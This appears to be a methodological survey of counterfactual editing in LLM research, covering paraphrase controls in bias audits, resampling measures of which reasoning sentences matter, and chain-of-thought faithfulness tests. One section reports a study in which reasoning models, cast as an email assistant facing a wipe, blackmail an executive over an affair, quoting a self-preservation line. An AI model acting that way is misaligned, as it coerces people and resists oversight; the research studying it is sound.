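To check that the procedure can detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for a model with 8 billion parameters and 96% for one with 70 billion, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than after paraphrasing. Making the patient one year older changed the answer hardly more often than paraphrasing did. The procedure can detect a huge effect and finds almost no effect from a trivial edit, but these checks don't show how well it detects a difference of a few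 points.

### Published findings re-examined

Gender was irrelevant to all 919 medical exam questions, which come from a collection called MedQA. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after gender swaps and 14.1% after paraphrases. A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer, 7.4% after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases, but for this model the difference between the two rates was statistically significant. The larger model therefore seems to have reacted to the gender swap itself, although paraphrasing alone changed nearly as many answers.

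The reanalysis of MedPerturb reversed more of the original conclusions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared the treatment decisions of four models and 36 medical students before and after edits to gender and style. It found the models' decisions less stable than the students', but did not use paraphrases as a control. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama models with 100 vignettes and three questions: whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit, or needs a test or referral. The edits swapped the gender, removed it, added hedges such as "maybe", or made the language more colorful with words such as "wow" and "really".

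With five measures of change, this gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all five involved the colorful edit and the smaller model. About 0.5 false positives would be expected after the correction, so the colorful edit probably had an effect. No gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

The choice of control made a large difference. The table counts combinations of edit, question and model in which the edit had significantly more effect than the control.

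| Control | Gender swapped or removed | Hedges added | Colorful language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt | 2 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Paraphrase of matched length | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Of the 14 effects that exceeded chance variation, 12 were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. The two rows also use different statistics, and Yang and colleagues don't try to determine how much of the gap comes from the control itself.

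Length matching worked much better for the gender edits than for the style edits. For gender, 98% of paraphrases were within 0.5 points of the target. Most style edits rewrote over half the text. Among edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases were within 0.5 points. The rest were too short, which makes the colorful edit look somewhat stronger than it is. But half of the colorful edit's paraphrases reached at least 97% of the target length, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

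Despite the reanalysis, models may still change their decisions more than clinicians do when someone rewrites a case, even if gender is not the reason. A larger follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with practicing physicians. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy on whether a patient needs a visit fell from 82.8% on the original texts to between 59% and 62% after each of the four kinds of edit. Similar drops after such different edits suggest that the model reacts to rewriting in general. This evidence is inconclusive because the style edits covered only two of the four datasets and the study had no paraphrase condition.

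Q-Pain is a set of 50 vignettes about pain treatment. Its developers reported racial disparities in GPT-2, an early language model. Yang and colleagues repeated the study with eight combinations of race and gender, which gives 28 pairs to compare. In five pairs, the model's probability of denying treatment differed significantly, and in three of these Asian men were at a disadvantage. In four of the five pairs, a matched paraphrase also changed the probability significantly, so Yang and colleagues doubt that race explains the differences.

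This argument is weaker than the paired tests, because two effects can both be significant and still differ in size or direction. Direct comparisons of Asian with White men and of Black with White men showed no effect of race beyond that of paraphrasing, but neither pair was among the five with significant differences.

### Checking the control paraphrases

A control paraphrase can change the meaning, as happened in one of the published examples. The post about arm pain ends with "Should I be worried?!" The colorful version is several times as long, so its control paraphrase also had to be long. In that paraphrase, the writer asks whether to "be worried or consider this urgent" and adds that the pain is more of an ache than a sharp stab. Both additions could affect whether a model recommends managing the pain at home.

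Such drift makes the test conservative, which strengthens a finding that a model is biased. But it also makes a finding of no bias more likely, which is a problem when that is the result a researcher hopes to show.

The researcher should therefore have the paraphrases judged for sameness of meaning before she sees the model's answers. She should then check the lengths again, since a judge may reject more of the long paraphrases. The paraphrases must also keep the target attribute. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) kept only pairs of paraphrases that retained the words marking the demographic group, which excluded most of the generated text.

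Two edits of equal length may still differ in where they change the text and in the kind of change they make. On the exam questions, each paraphrase changed one randomly chosen sentence, while gendered words can appear throughout a vignette. According to *Say It Another Way*, averaging over several kinds of paraphrase often hides the effects of particular kinds, so a control made of synonym swaps could give a different result from one that reorders clauses.

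Experiments with names allow a closer match. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the name. In one control, all the names came from the same race and gender group. Like the targeted edit, this control replaces one name with another, so nobody has to judge whether a paraphrase preserves the meaning. But this can't be done with pronouns, because English has no second set of female pronouns.

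Another control varied only a hobby or a neighborhood, which changes the meaning but should be irrelevant to the decision. When asked to rank otherwise identical candidates, the models tied them every time, whether they differed in a hobby or in a name that signaled race. Without this control, the ties could have looked like special caution about race.

### Equal flip rates can hide a direction

In a hypothetical experiment, a model reads vignettes about 1,000 male patients and decides whether to admit each one. The researcher first changes every patient to a woman, then returns to the original vignettes and paraphrases them.

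| | Gender swap | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from "admit" to "send home" | 149 | 71 |
| Changed from "send home" to "admit" | 0 | 70 |
| Flip rate | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Change in admission rate | −14.9 points | −0.1 points |

The flip rates differ by 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points if the two sets of flips are independent. A test on the flip rates would therefore find no effect of gender. Yet the model admits 149 fewer patients when they are women, while the paraphrases barely change the number of admissions. If the direction of each flip were random, the chance of all 149 going the same way would be practically zero.

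Measuring the divergence for each item doesn't solve this, because the JSD, like the flip rate, measures the size of a change but not its direction. A fall in the probability of admission from 0.95 to 0.85 has the same JSD as a rise from 0.85 to 0.95.

Flip rates are also insensitive when a model's answers vary from run to run. Let *p* be the probability of recommending an opioid before an edit and *q* the probability afterwards. The expected flip rate between one answer to each version, minus the average flip rate between two answers to the same version, is

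$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If the edit lowers the probability of a recommendation from 0.6 to 0.5, the flip rate is 50%, just one point above the 49% from repeated sampling alone. *Instability Floors* (2026), which studies clinical models, therefore warns that a flip rate within the range of chance variation is not evidence of no effect.

Yang and colleagues' solution is a regression on the signed change:

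$$y_{\text{edited},i} - y_{\text{control},i} = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

*y* is the log-odds of one answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's. The indicator $d_i$ is +1 if the edit changes the person to a woman and −1 if it changes the person to a man. The estimate of β is the average change in *y*, with the sign reversed for edits to a man, so changes with no consistent direction average out. For example, if one edit to a woman lowers the log-odds of admission by 0.6 and one edit to a man raises them by 0.4, β is −0.5.

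They tested this on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of professional biographies, using two Qwen models to classify 4,472 people as professors or nurses. Gender swaps raised the flip rate by less than one percentage point compared with paraphrases. In the regression, however, changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a 50% probability to 38%. Most answers didn't change because the models already gave one occupation a very high probability. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's flip rate no longer differed significantly from the control, but the effect in the regression was still clear.

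The regression requires an outcome with a direction. A choice between "admit" and "send home" has one, but a choice among four diagnoses has one only if the researcher singles out one diagnosis or ranks them, for instance by severity. The one-sided test that Yang and colleagues use also needs a predicted direction, which the researcher should choose before seeing the results. Yang and colleagues compute log-odds from the model's word probabilities. Some commercial models don't provide these, but the researcher can instead sample repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears.

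The effect must also go in a consistent direction. If a model favors women with chest pain and men with back pain, the average gap may be zero. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice, recommends reporting both how large the gaps between groups are and how consistently the same groups come out ahead. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) words each scenario in several ways so that the effects of wording cancel in a signed difference. All the noticeable bias came from nine of its 15 scenarios, so an average over all 15 would have understated it.

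Direction also matters in Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions such as whether to approve a request. They tested 14 demographic changes to a reference profile, a 60-year-old white man, across 70 scenarios. Describing the person as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than matched paraphrases, but none of the tests accounted for the direction of the effect.

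They explain that the regression applies less directly here because each change is measured against one fixed profile. Yet they used it for Q-Pain, which also had a fixed reference, White patients. They omit a simple test, which is to compare the average rise of 1.00 with the average signed change after paraphrasing. If paraphrases raise and lower the answer equally often, the demographic effect could be real even though it is no larger than a typical paraphrase's effect.

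A signed test still benefits from a control, because rewording alone can shift a model's output consistently in one direction. In the Q-Pain reanalysis, all 28 sets of paraphrases shifted GPT-2's average probability of denying treatment, and each shift was significant at the 5% level. The double rewriting that Reber and colleagues propose would also remove such a consistent shift.

### Supporting a claim of no effect

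When a gender swap appears to have no more effect than a paraphrase, the experiment may have been too small to detect the difference. For the smaller model on the exam questions, the reported p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points for the difference of 0.8. The experiment could therefore have missed a difference of about 3 percentage points in how often gender swaps and paraphrases change answers, with gender swaps changing more. The MedPerturb reanalysis used only 100 vignettes, so it could miss even larger effects on the flip rate.

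A researcher can test what her experiment can detect by adding a bias of known size to the data. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings. When they planted a disparity of 0.50, they recovered 0.48, but they could not distinguish their estimates for planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. This check is more useful than asking whether the patient is male, because it includes effects as small as those in dispute.

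In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the largest effect she would consider negligible, and concludes that the true effect is smaller only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied this test to signed differences on the Q-Pain vignettes, using 17 configurations of more recent models. They compared seven combinations of race and sex with a White man, first stating race and sex and then signaling them through names. Of 238 differences in rated pain severity, 237 were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

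The evidence was weaker for treatment, where only 170 of the 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within 5 percentage points. In nine of the 17 configurations, the model offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so the experiment could hardly have shown another group receiving opioids more often.

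## Measuring the importance of a reasoning sentence by resampling it

A reasoning trace can run to hundreds of sentences, and some affect the final answer far more than others. To measure a sentence's importance, Bogdan and colleagues have the model write replacements for it and measure how the answers change. Editing each sentence by hand would be slow, and the edits might not resemble anything the model would write. Their results depend on the rule for deciding which replacements differ in meaning from the original.

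### From one trace to thousands of continuations

Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, on ten problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. For each problem they took one trace that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer, which gave them 20 traces. For each sentence, they compared the answers from 100 continuations that start just before it with those from 100 that start just after it, leaving out runs whose replacement had a similarity to the original above the median, 0.8. The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

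$$\text{importance}(S_i) = KL\big(\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, *A* is the final answer when the trace keeps the original, *A*′ is the final answer after a replacement, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Each set of continuations is used twice, because those that start just after one sentence also start just before the next. Even so, a trace of 150 sentences needs about 15,000 continuations.

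A language model sorted the sentences into eight types. The table shows the four most common ones, with examples from the researchers' taxonomy.

| Type | Share of sentences | Example | Usual replacement | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 32.7% | "Substituting r = 5: A = π × 5² = 25π" | Another computation | Lower |
| Recalling a fact | 20.1% | "The formula for the area of a circle is A = πr²" | Often another type | Lower |
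| Planning | 15.5% | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula" | Often another type | Higher |
| Managing uncertainty | 14.0% | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" | Another expression of uncertainty | Higher |

Planning and uncertainty sentences also ranked highest in importance when the researchers repeated the experiment on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers call sentences with an outsized effect "thought anchors".

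The column of usual replacements shows that the measure makes different comparisons for different sentence types. When the model replaces a plan, it often writes a calculation or recalls a fact, so the importance of a plan is partly the effect of planning at all. A calculation is usually replaced by another calculation, so its importance is the effect of doing this calculation rather than a neighboring one. Two types can therefore differ in importance because their usual replacements differ.

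The ranking may also be specific to mathematics. In a short replication on legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, the anchors were mostly sentences that recall facts. This makes sense if legal conclusions depend more on which facts and rules the model recalls than on the order in which it works through them.

### Why forced answers give a different ranking

An older method, often called early exit, needs less compute than resampling. It interrupts the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer changes from one interruption to the next, researchers attribute the change to the sentence in between. The method is still in use. For example, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* to study how answers form in the traces of several model families.

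When Bogdan and colleagues applied forced answers to their own traces, computation sentences ranked as the most important. The trace about the number 66666 shows why. The turning point is the thirteenth sentence, where the model starts converting the number to decimal, but the conversion takes many more sentences. If the model has to answer right after the thirteenth sentence, it has nothing new to base an answer on, and its forced answers there were still wrong. The method therefore attributes the right answer to a later sentence that works out the result.

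Forced answers show when the model could first have answered correctly, which a researcher needs to know to stop it early and save computation. They are a poor way to find out what led the model to the correct answer, because they cut off the reasoning that would have followed from a sentence. A researcher who wants to know which decision led to a mistake therefore needs the continuations.

### How the filter changes the result

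Suppose the model has written "Let me check this by converting the number to decimal." When the trace keeps this sentence, 80% of the runs answer "19" and 20% answer "20". The researcher resamples the sentence 100 times. In 60 cases the model writes a near-copy, and these runs also split 80/20. In the other 40 cases it writes something different, and these runs split 30/70.

| Runs compared with the original | Number of runs | "19" | "20" | Importance |
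|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replacements | 100 | 60% | 40% | 0.10 |
| Only the different ones | 40 | 30% | 70% | 0.58 |
| Only the ones a stricter cut-off labels different | 8 | 50% | 50% | 0.22 |

The importance is in nats, the unit of the KL divergence with natural logarithms.

Filtering out the copies raises the importance almost sixfold, from 0.10 to 0.58, though the sentence and the 100 runs are the same. In the last row, the researcher lowers the similarity cut-off so that only replacements very unlike the original count as different, and the importance falls to 0.22.

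There are two possible reasons for this fall. The eight remaining sentences may be a different sort of alternative, such as a new approach to the problem that works half the time, while the 32 that the stricter rule drops may mostly accept "20". The measure would then be comparing the check with a different kind of sentence. The fall may also be due to chance. If each of the eight runs had a 30% chance of ending in "19", four or more would do so in about one sample in five.

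The example supports Bogdan and colleagues' warning about having fewer than ten different replacements. With eight runs and a true split of 30/70, the true importance is 0.58, but the estimate ranges from 0.22 to 1.06 in 88% of samples.

Small samples also push the estimate upwards on average. The KL divergence can't be negative, so chance differences between two sets of runs never cancel out. If a sentence has no effect at all and its replacements also lead to an 80/20 split, eight runs will still give it an average importance of about 0.07. With 100 runs, the figure is about 0.005. For a sentence with little or no effect, the average excess is roughly

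$$\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

where *K* is the number of common answers and *n* is the number of replacement runs, provided that *n* is not too small. Five common answers and 40 runs therefore add about 0.05. This treats the answers with the original sentence as known exactly, but they also come from a sample, which adds a similar amount for its own size.

The excess is largest for the sentences with the fewest different replacements, which tended to be computations in the 20 traces. Noise should therefore have made computations look more important than they are. They still ranked below plans and expressions of uncertainty, so this bias can't explain the ranking. Filter mistakes are a more likely explanation, because an encoder that scores "25π" and "20π" as near-copies removes the replacements that would show what a calculation contributes.

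Rare answers can also make the importance infinite. If one of the eight runs ends in "21" and none of the runs with the original sentence does, the formula divides by zero. The researcher can avoid this by adding a small constant to every count, but with eight runs the choice of constant can noticeably change the result.

It would help to know how much the choice of encoder matters. *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* computed the measure with embeddings from two sources, but only on one problem with 12 continuations. If half the replacements are copies, that leaves six runs, too few to separate the encoder's effect from noise.

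### Whether the unfiltered measure can overestimate

Bogdan and colleagues also report a version without the filter, called resampling importance. They say it may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to rewrite in much the same way. In the worked example it underestimates their importance instead, and we should normally expect this because of a general property of the KL divergence.

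Let *P* be the distribution of answers with the original sentence, *C* the distribution after near-copies and *D* the distribution after different replacements. If near-copies make up a share λ of the replacements, the unfiltered distribution is the mixture $M = \lambda C + (1-\lambda)D$. The KL divergence is convex, which means that mixing distributions never gives a larger divergence than the weighted average of their separate divergences:

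$$KL(M\|P) \;\le\; \lambda\,KL(C\|P) + (1-\lambda)\,KL(D\|P)$$

If the near-copies have the same effect as the original, *C* equals *P* and the first term on the right is zero. The unfiltered importance is then at most 1 − λ times the filtered importance. In the example, the limit is 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.23, and the actual value is 0.10.

The gap grows as copies become more common. If the model wrote 90 near-copies and 10 different sentences, with the same splits as before, the filtered importance would still be 0.58 but the unfiltered importance would be 0.007. Without the filter, a sentence the model almost always writes looks unimportant, no matter how large its effect is.

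The remark is right only if the near-copies lead to different answers from the original. This can happen if the model reacts to small changes in wording, or if the filter makes mistakes. Suppose the 100 replacements consist of 20 real copies, 40 short reversals such as "There's no need to check this by converting the number to decimal", and 40 other steps. The copies and the other steps lead to "19" in 80% of runs, and the reversals in 20%. An encoder that confuses reversals with copies labels 60 sentences "same" and leaves only the other steps.

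| Method | Runs compared | "19" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that confuses reversals with copies | 40 | 80% | 0 |
| No filter | 100 | 56% | 0.15 |
| Correct filter | 80 | 50% | 0.22 |

The unfiltered measure is now higher than the filtered one and closer to the correct value. A researcher can check the filter by computing both measures for every sentence. If the unfiltered importance is clearly higher, either the model's output depends on wording or the filter is discarding sentences that differ in meaning. Reading a few of the sentences the filter discarded as copies will usually show which explanation is right.

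### When a removed idea comes back

If the model skips the check at sentence 13 but does the conversion at sentence 20, the answers hardly change, so the check looks unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore follow the idea through the rest of the trace.

The researchers applied the method to a fictional scenario in which the model acts as Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B, and resampled every sentence 100 times. A language-model judge sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

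They measure how persistent an idea is by its resilience, which they compute as follows:

1. Resample from the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new continuation that is most similar to the target.
3. If its similarity is above the cut-off, which is again a median, add one to the score and resample from that sentence.
4. Repeat until no sentence in the continuation is similar enough, or until a maximum number of rounds.

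Suppose the target is "The plan is to threaten Kyle with exposure." After the first resampling, the model writes, eight sentences later, that it could warn Kyle that the affair will come out. The researcher resamples from there, and the idea appears again. After the third resampling it does not appear, so the resilience is 2. The researcher always compares new sentences with the original target, which prevents a series of small changes from leading the search to a different idea.

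Counterfactual++ importance then compares only those runs in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = KL\big(\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big)$$

The only change from the earlier formula is that the condition now covers every later sentence as well as the replacement.

With the original measure, all types of sentence had roughly the same importance, so no one could tell which kind of reasoning led to blackmail. With the new one, planning sentences stood out, while statements of self-preservation such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. These statements also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues report that critical plans are hard to remove but that removing them has large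 effects.

They interpret this as evidence that the models recognized their leverage over Kyle, formed a plan and acted on it, and that the statements about survival served more as justification. They call the self-preservation result a null finding but don't consider it definitive, because they observe only text and a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes.

The values of 0.001 to 0.003 are too small to distinguish from zero. Comparing two sets of 100 runs with a mix of two outcomes would typically give about 0.01 by chance. An importance near zero could mean either that the idea has no influence or that the method failed to remove it. For example, "My survival comes first" and "The 5 p.m. wipe can't go ahead" express the same concern in different words. If the encoder gives them a low similarity, the method would count the concern as gone when the model has only rephrased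 it. We would expect low resilience in that case too. The scenario's emails also keep the wipe in the model's context, whatever the model writes. However, inserting statements of self-preservation also had almost no effect, which is some evidence that the idea has no influence.

The original measure gave similar scores to every type of sentence, which Macar and colleagues attribute to ideas that return after removal. This can explain why plans looked less important than they are, but not why statements of self-preservation looked more important, since removing an idea everywhere should normally matter at least as much as removing one mention of it. Noise may also contribute. With six categories of response and about 50 different replacements per sentence, chance alone could raise every type's score by up to about 0.05, which would hide small differences between types.

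Plans may score high on importance partly because of how importance is defined. A trace that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever made the model leave the idea out. Suppose that in some runs the model considers whether blackmail is ethical and decides against it. These runs contain no plan and no blackmail, so the measure attributes the absence of blackmail to the missing plan, even though the ethical decision caused it. Resampling from the point where the plan reappears reduces this problem because it keeps the reasoning that led up to the plan. But the comparison still includes only runs in which the plan eventually stopped reappearing.

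### Longer traces produce more accidental matches

Searching a whole continuation for the closest match is more likely to find a match when the continuation is longer. Suppose each later sentence has a 1% chance of exceeding the cut-off by accident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accidental match is then 39% in a continuation of 50 sentences and 95% in one of 300. The median cut-off doesn't account for this, because it comes from comparing each original with a single replacement.

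This affects both measures. A model that writes long traces will appear to have more resilient ideas than one that writes short traces, and a sentence near the start of a trace will appear more resilient than one near the end. For counterfactual++ importance, long continuations rarely count as free of the idea, so the runs that remain will tend to be short, and short runs may lead to different outcomes for other reasons.

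Bogdan and colleagues use the same kind of search to measure how one sentence influences another. They compute how often a sentence resembling *j* appears when the trace keeps sentence *i*, and subtract how often one appears when the model rewrites *i*. The subtraction largely cancels accidental matches, since both sets of continuations contain about the same number of them if they are about equally long.

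In one example trace, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Its sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the probability that it would next decide to go through every step again. An earlier sentence, which added up all the 4s, lowered the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22. The same kind of subtraction would make resilience easier to interpret. The researcher could take a target sentence from an unrelated trace, run the same search on the same continuations, and subtract the number of rounds that sentence appears to survive. She could also search only a fixed number of sentences after each cut.

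### Scoring a step by its advantage

All these measures depend on judging whether two sentences mean the same. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure that avoids the judgment altogether. They borrow the concept of advantage from reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good outcomes:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

*V*(*s*) is the probability that the model reaches a chosen answer if it continues from the text so far, *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same probability after the model has written the step *a*. The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one that the original trace gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the original trace's answer because it shows what led the model to its actual answer, right or wrong. They call this version self-advantage.

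In the worked example, 80% of runs reach "19" with the sentence and 60% reach it when the model continues from just before, so the advantage is +0.20. No run has to be dropped, and the sign shows that the sentence helped. But near-copies now count as part of what the model would have done anyway. If they have the same effect as the original, the advantage is

$$A = (1-\lambda)\,(p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{different}})$$

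With 60 near-copies, this is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.20. With 90, it would be only 0.05, even though the original is still 50 percentage points better than the alternatives.

The advantage therefore measures how far a step moved the model away from what it was already likely to do, while counterfactual importance measures what would have happened if the model had done something else. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression, which reaches the right answer from any point in its trace. A step that evaluates part of the expression is necessary, since a substantively different step might have led to a wrong answer, yet its advantage is zero. They don't regard this as a flaw, because the step adds nothing to what was already predictable. Someone looking for where a trace went wrong would agree, but someone who wants to know whether the model relies on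 a step still needs to compare it with alternatives, and so needs a rule for deciding which sentences count as alternatives.

Du and colleagues also object to the KL divergence because it doesn't show whether a step made the right answer more or less likely, and because it changes when runs shift between answers the researcher doesn't care about. Suppose a step leaves the right answer at 60% of runs but moves one wrong answer from 10% to 30% and another from 30% to 10%. The KL divergence is 0.22, while the advantage for the right answer is zero. The second objection doesn't apply if the researcher cares which mistake the model makes.

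The paper opens with two steps from one trace of a model working on a competition geometry problem. In one, the model checks whether it "made an error in the problem setup". In the other, it writes, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The first step didn't change the model's probability of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second led it to find a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%. A sentence encoder might well place these steps close together, and a taxonomy of sentence types would probably give them the same label. Their effects differed because only the second step checked the place where the mistake was, which can't be learned by comparing the two texts.

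For a binary decision, averaging a signed difference like this over many traces also takes little compute. Macar and colleagues did this with a model deciding whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and continued once from each sentence, instead of 100 times. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the probability of "yes" within each group. For one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the probability by 7.5 percentage points, apparently because it made clear that the choice was about an interview and not yet the final hiring decision. "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a "no" 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the decision has already been made by then. This method again requires judging which sentences are similar, but only to group them for averaging.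 If a group contains sentences with opposite effects, the average hides them.

### Finding the steps that matter

The advantage needs no filter, but its estimate is still noisy. Du and colleagues sample 50 continuations from each step. If the true probability is 50% both before and after a step, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so many steps with no effect will seem to have one. Testing each of several hundred steps separately would produce many false positives, and correcting for the number of tests would hide real effects.

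They therefore assume that the probability stays constant for a stretch of steps, then jumps. A standard algorithm divides the trace into these stretches, so they can combine the runs on each side of a jump. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% chance that its jump exceeds 10 percentage points. Several small jumps in the same direction could add up to a large change without any step counting as consequential.

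The experiments tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks. These models can write either a long reasoning trace, in thinking mode, or a shorter step-by-step solution. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of all steps in the smallest model's shorter solutions and even less in its thinking mode. They were more common on hard problems, where almost every solution had at least one. On easy problems, the model is usually likely to reach its final answer from the start, so any one step can change little. The share of solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61% in thinking mode.

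In correct solutions, the steps most often consequential were those that manage uncertainty, along with checks of earlier work when thinking mode was off and computations when it was on. In incorrect solutions, the statement of the final answer was most often consequential in both modes. This suggests that with thinking mode off, the model often made up a wrong answer at the very end instead of building towards it. With thinking mode on, several other types of step also influenced the model, and it reached its wrong answer gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%.

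Like Bogdan and colleagues, Du and colleagues found that uncertainty is important, but the high rank of computations in thinking mode disagrees with the earlier results. The lack of a filter is unlikely to be the reason. Computations have more near-copies than other steps, and near-copies shrink the advantage, so leaving out the filter should have moved computations down the ranking. Du and colleagues also studied different models, divided the text into paragraphs instead of sentences, and counted how many steps passed a threshold instead of averaging their effects, and these differences could explain the disagreement. The embedding filter that Bogdan and colleagues used may also have dropped calculations that differed only in a number.

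Researchers can also resample single tokens. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow et al., 2024) tested whether a text contains forking tokens, where a different choice leads to a very different outcome. It found many, including some that were only punctuation marks. The model's vocabulary lists the alternative tokens and the model assigns each a probability, so researchers don't have to judge which ones are distinct. But two distinct tokens can have the same meaning. If "check" and "verify" lead to different answers, for example, the analysis shows that the model is sensitive to word choice. To learn whether the meaning matters, researchers would still have to group the alternatives by meaning.

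Resampling takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a language model could identify the important steps by reading the trace. Du and colleagues tested this by asking other models to rate each step's advantage from the text. Even the best was far less accurate than is possible given the noise in the estimates. Models trained for the task did better on incorrect solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55–60% were consequential, which is about the maximum possible given the noise. On correct solutions, only 8–16% were, compared with a possible 72%. The gap may be partly an artifact, since the consequential step in an incorrect solution is often the final answer, which is easy to spot.

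## Editing text to test whether explanations are faithful

Language models often explain their answers, either in a reasoning trace before the answer or in a separate explanation. An explanation is faithful if it matches what led to the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they edit some text and check whether the model's behavior changes as the explanation implies.

Some tests edit a model's reasoning trace to find out whether its answer depends on the trace. Others edit the input to find out whether the explanation mentions the parts of the question that influenced the answer. A model can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. For example, a hint in the question might lead a model to write biased reasoning that doesn't mention the hint, and the model might then base its answer on that reasoning.

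| Test | Text edited | Alternative | Result that counts as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Trace | The same reasoning in other words | The model becomes less accurate |
| Inserted mistake | Trace | The same step with an error in it | The answer stays the same |
| Counterfactual editor | Input | The input with added words that change the answer | The new explanation mentions none of the added words |
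| Concept edit | Input | The question with one fact changed or removed | Explanations omit influential facts or cite facts with little influence |
| Counterfactual simulation | Input | A related question | The model's answer contradicts what its explanation implies |
| Hint | Input | The same question without the hint | The hint changes the answer, but the trace doesn't mention it |

### Rewording the trace and adding mistakes to it

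Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed both trace tests in the table. They applied the tests to a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's traces were short, averaging four sentences.

For the inserted-mistake test, a version of the model without assistant training rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. With 20% in place of 24%, it got 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. Still choosing 7.2% would have suggested that it had settled on the answer before reasoning.

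The paraphrase test checks whether the wording of a reasoning trace contains information that helps the model but that a reader would miss. A language model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the trace, and the original model wrote the rest. A drop in accuracy would mean that something besides the meaning of the reasoning had been helping the model.

Mistakes inserted into the reasoning changed about 52% of answers to algebra problems but only 7% of answers to easy science questions, averaged over the position of the mistake. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy on nearly every question set. This is weaker evidence against information hidden in the wording than it seems, because reasoning helped much only on the algebra problems, where it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the other seven sets, reasoning added less than 5 percentage points or lowered accuracy,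 so a paraphrase had little benefit to remove.

The paraphrase test needs edits that keep the meaning, and the inserted-mistake test needs edits that change it. Filtering the edits with a judge that leans towards "same" or "different" therefore biases the two tests in opposite directions.

| The judge is too ready to answer | Paraphrase test | Inserted-mistake test |
|---|---|---|
| "Same" | Paraphrases that change the meaning get in and lower accuracy, so the model looks less faithful | Only blatant mistakes remain, which probably change more answers, so the model looks more faithful |
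| "Different" | Only light rewordings remain, which may preserve hidden information, so the model looks more faithful | Harmless rewordings count as mistakes and change few answers, so the model looks less faithful |

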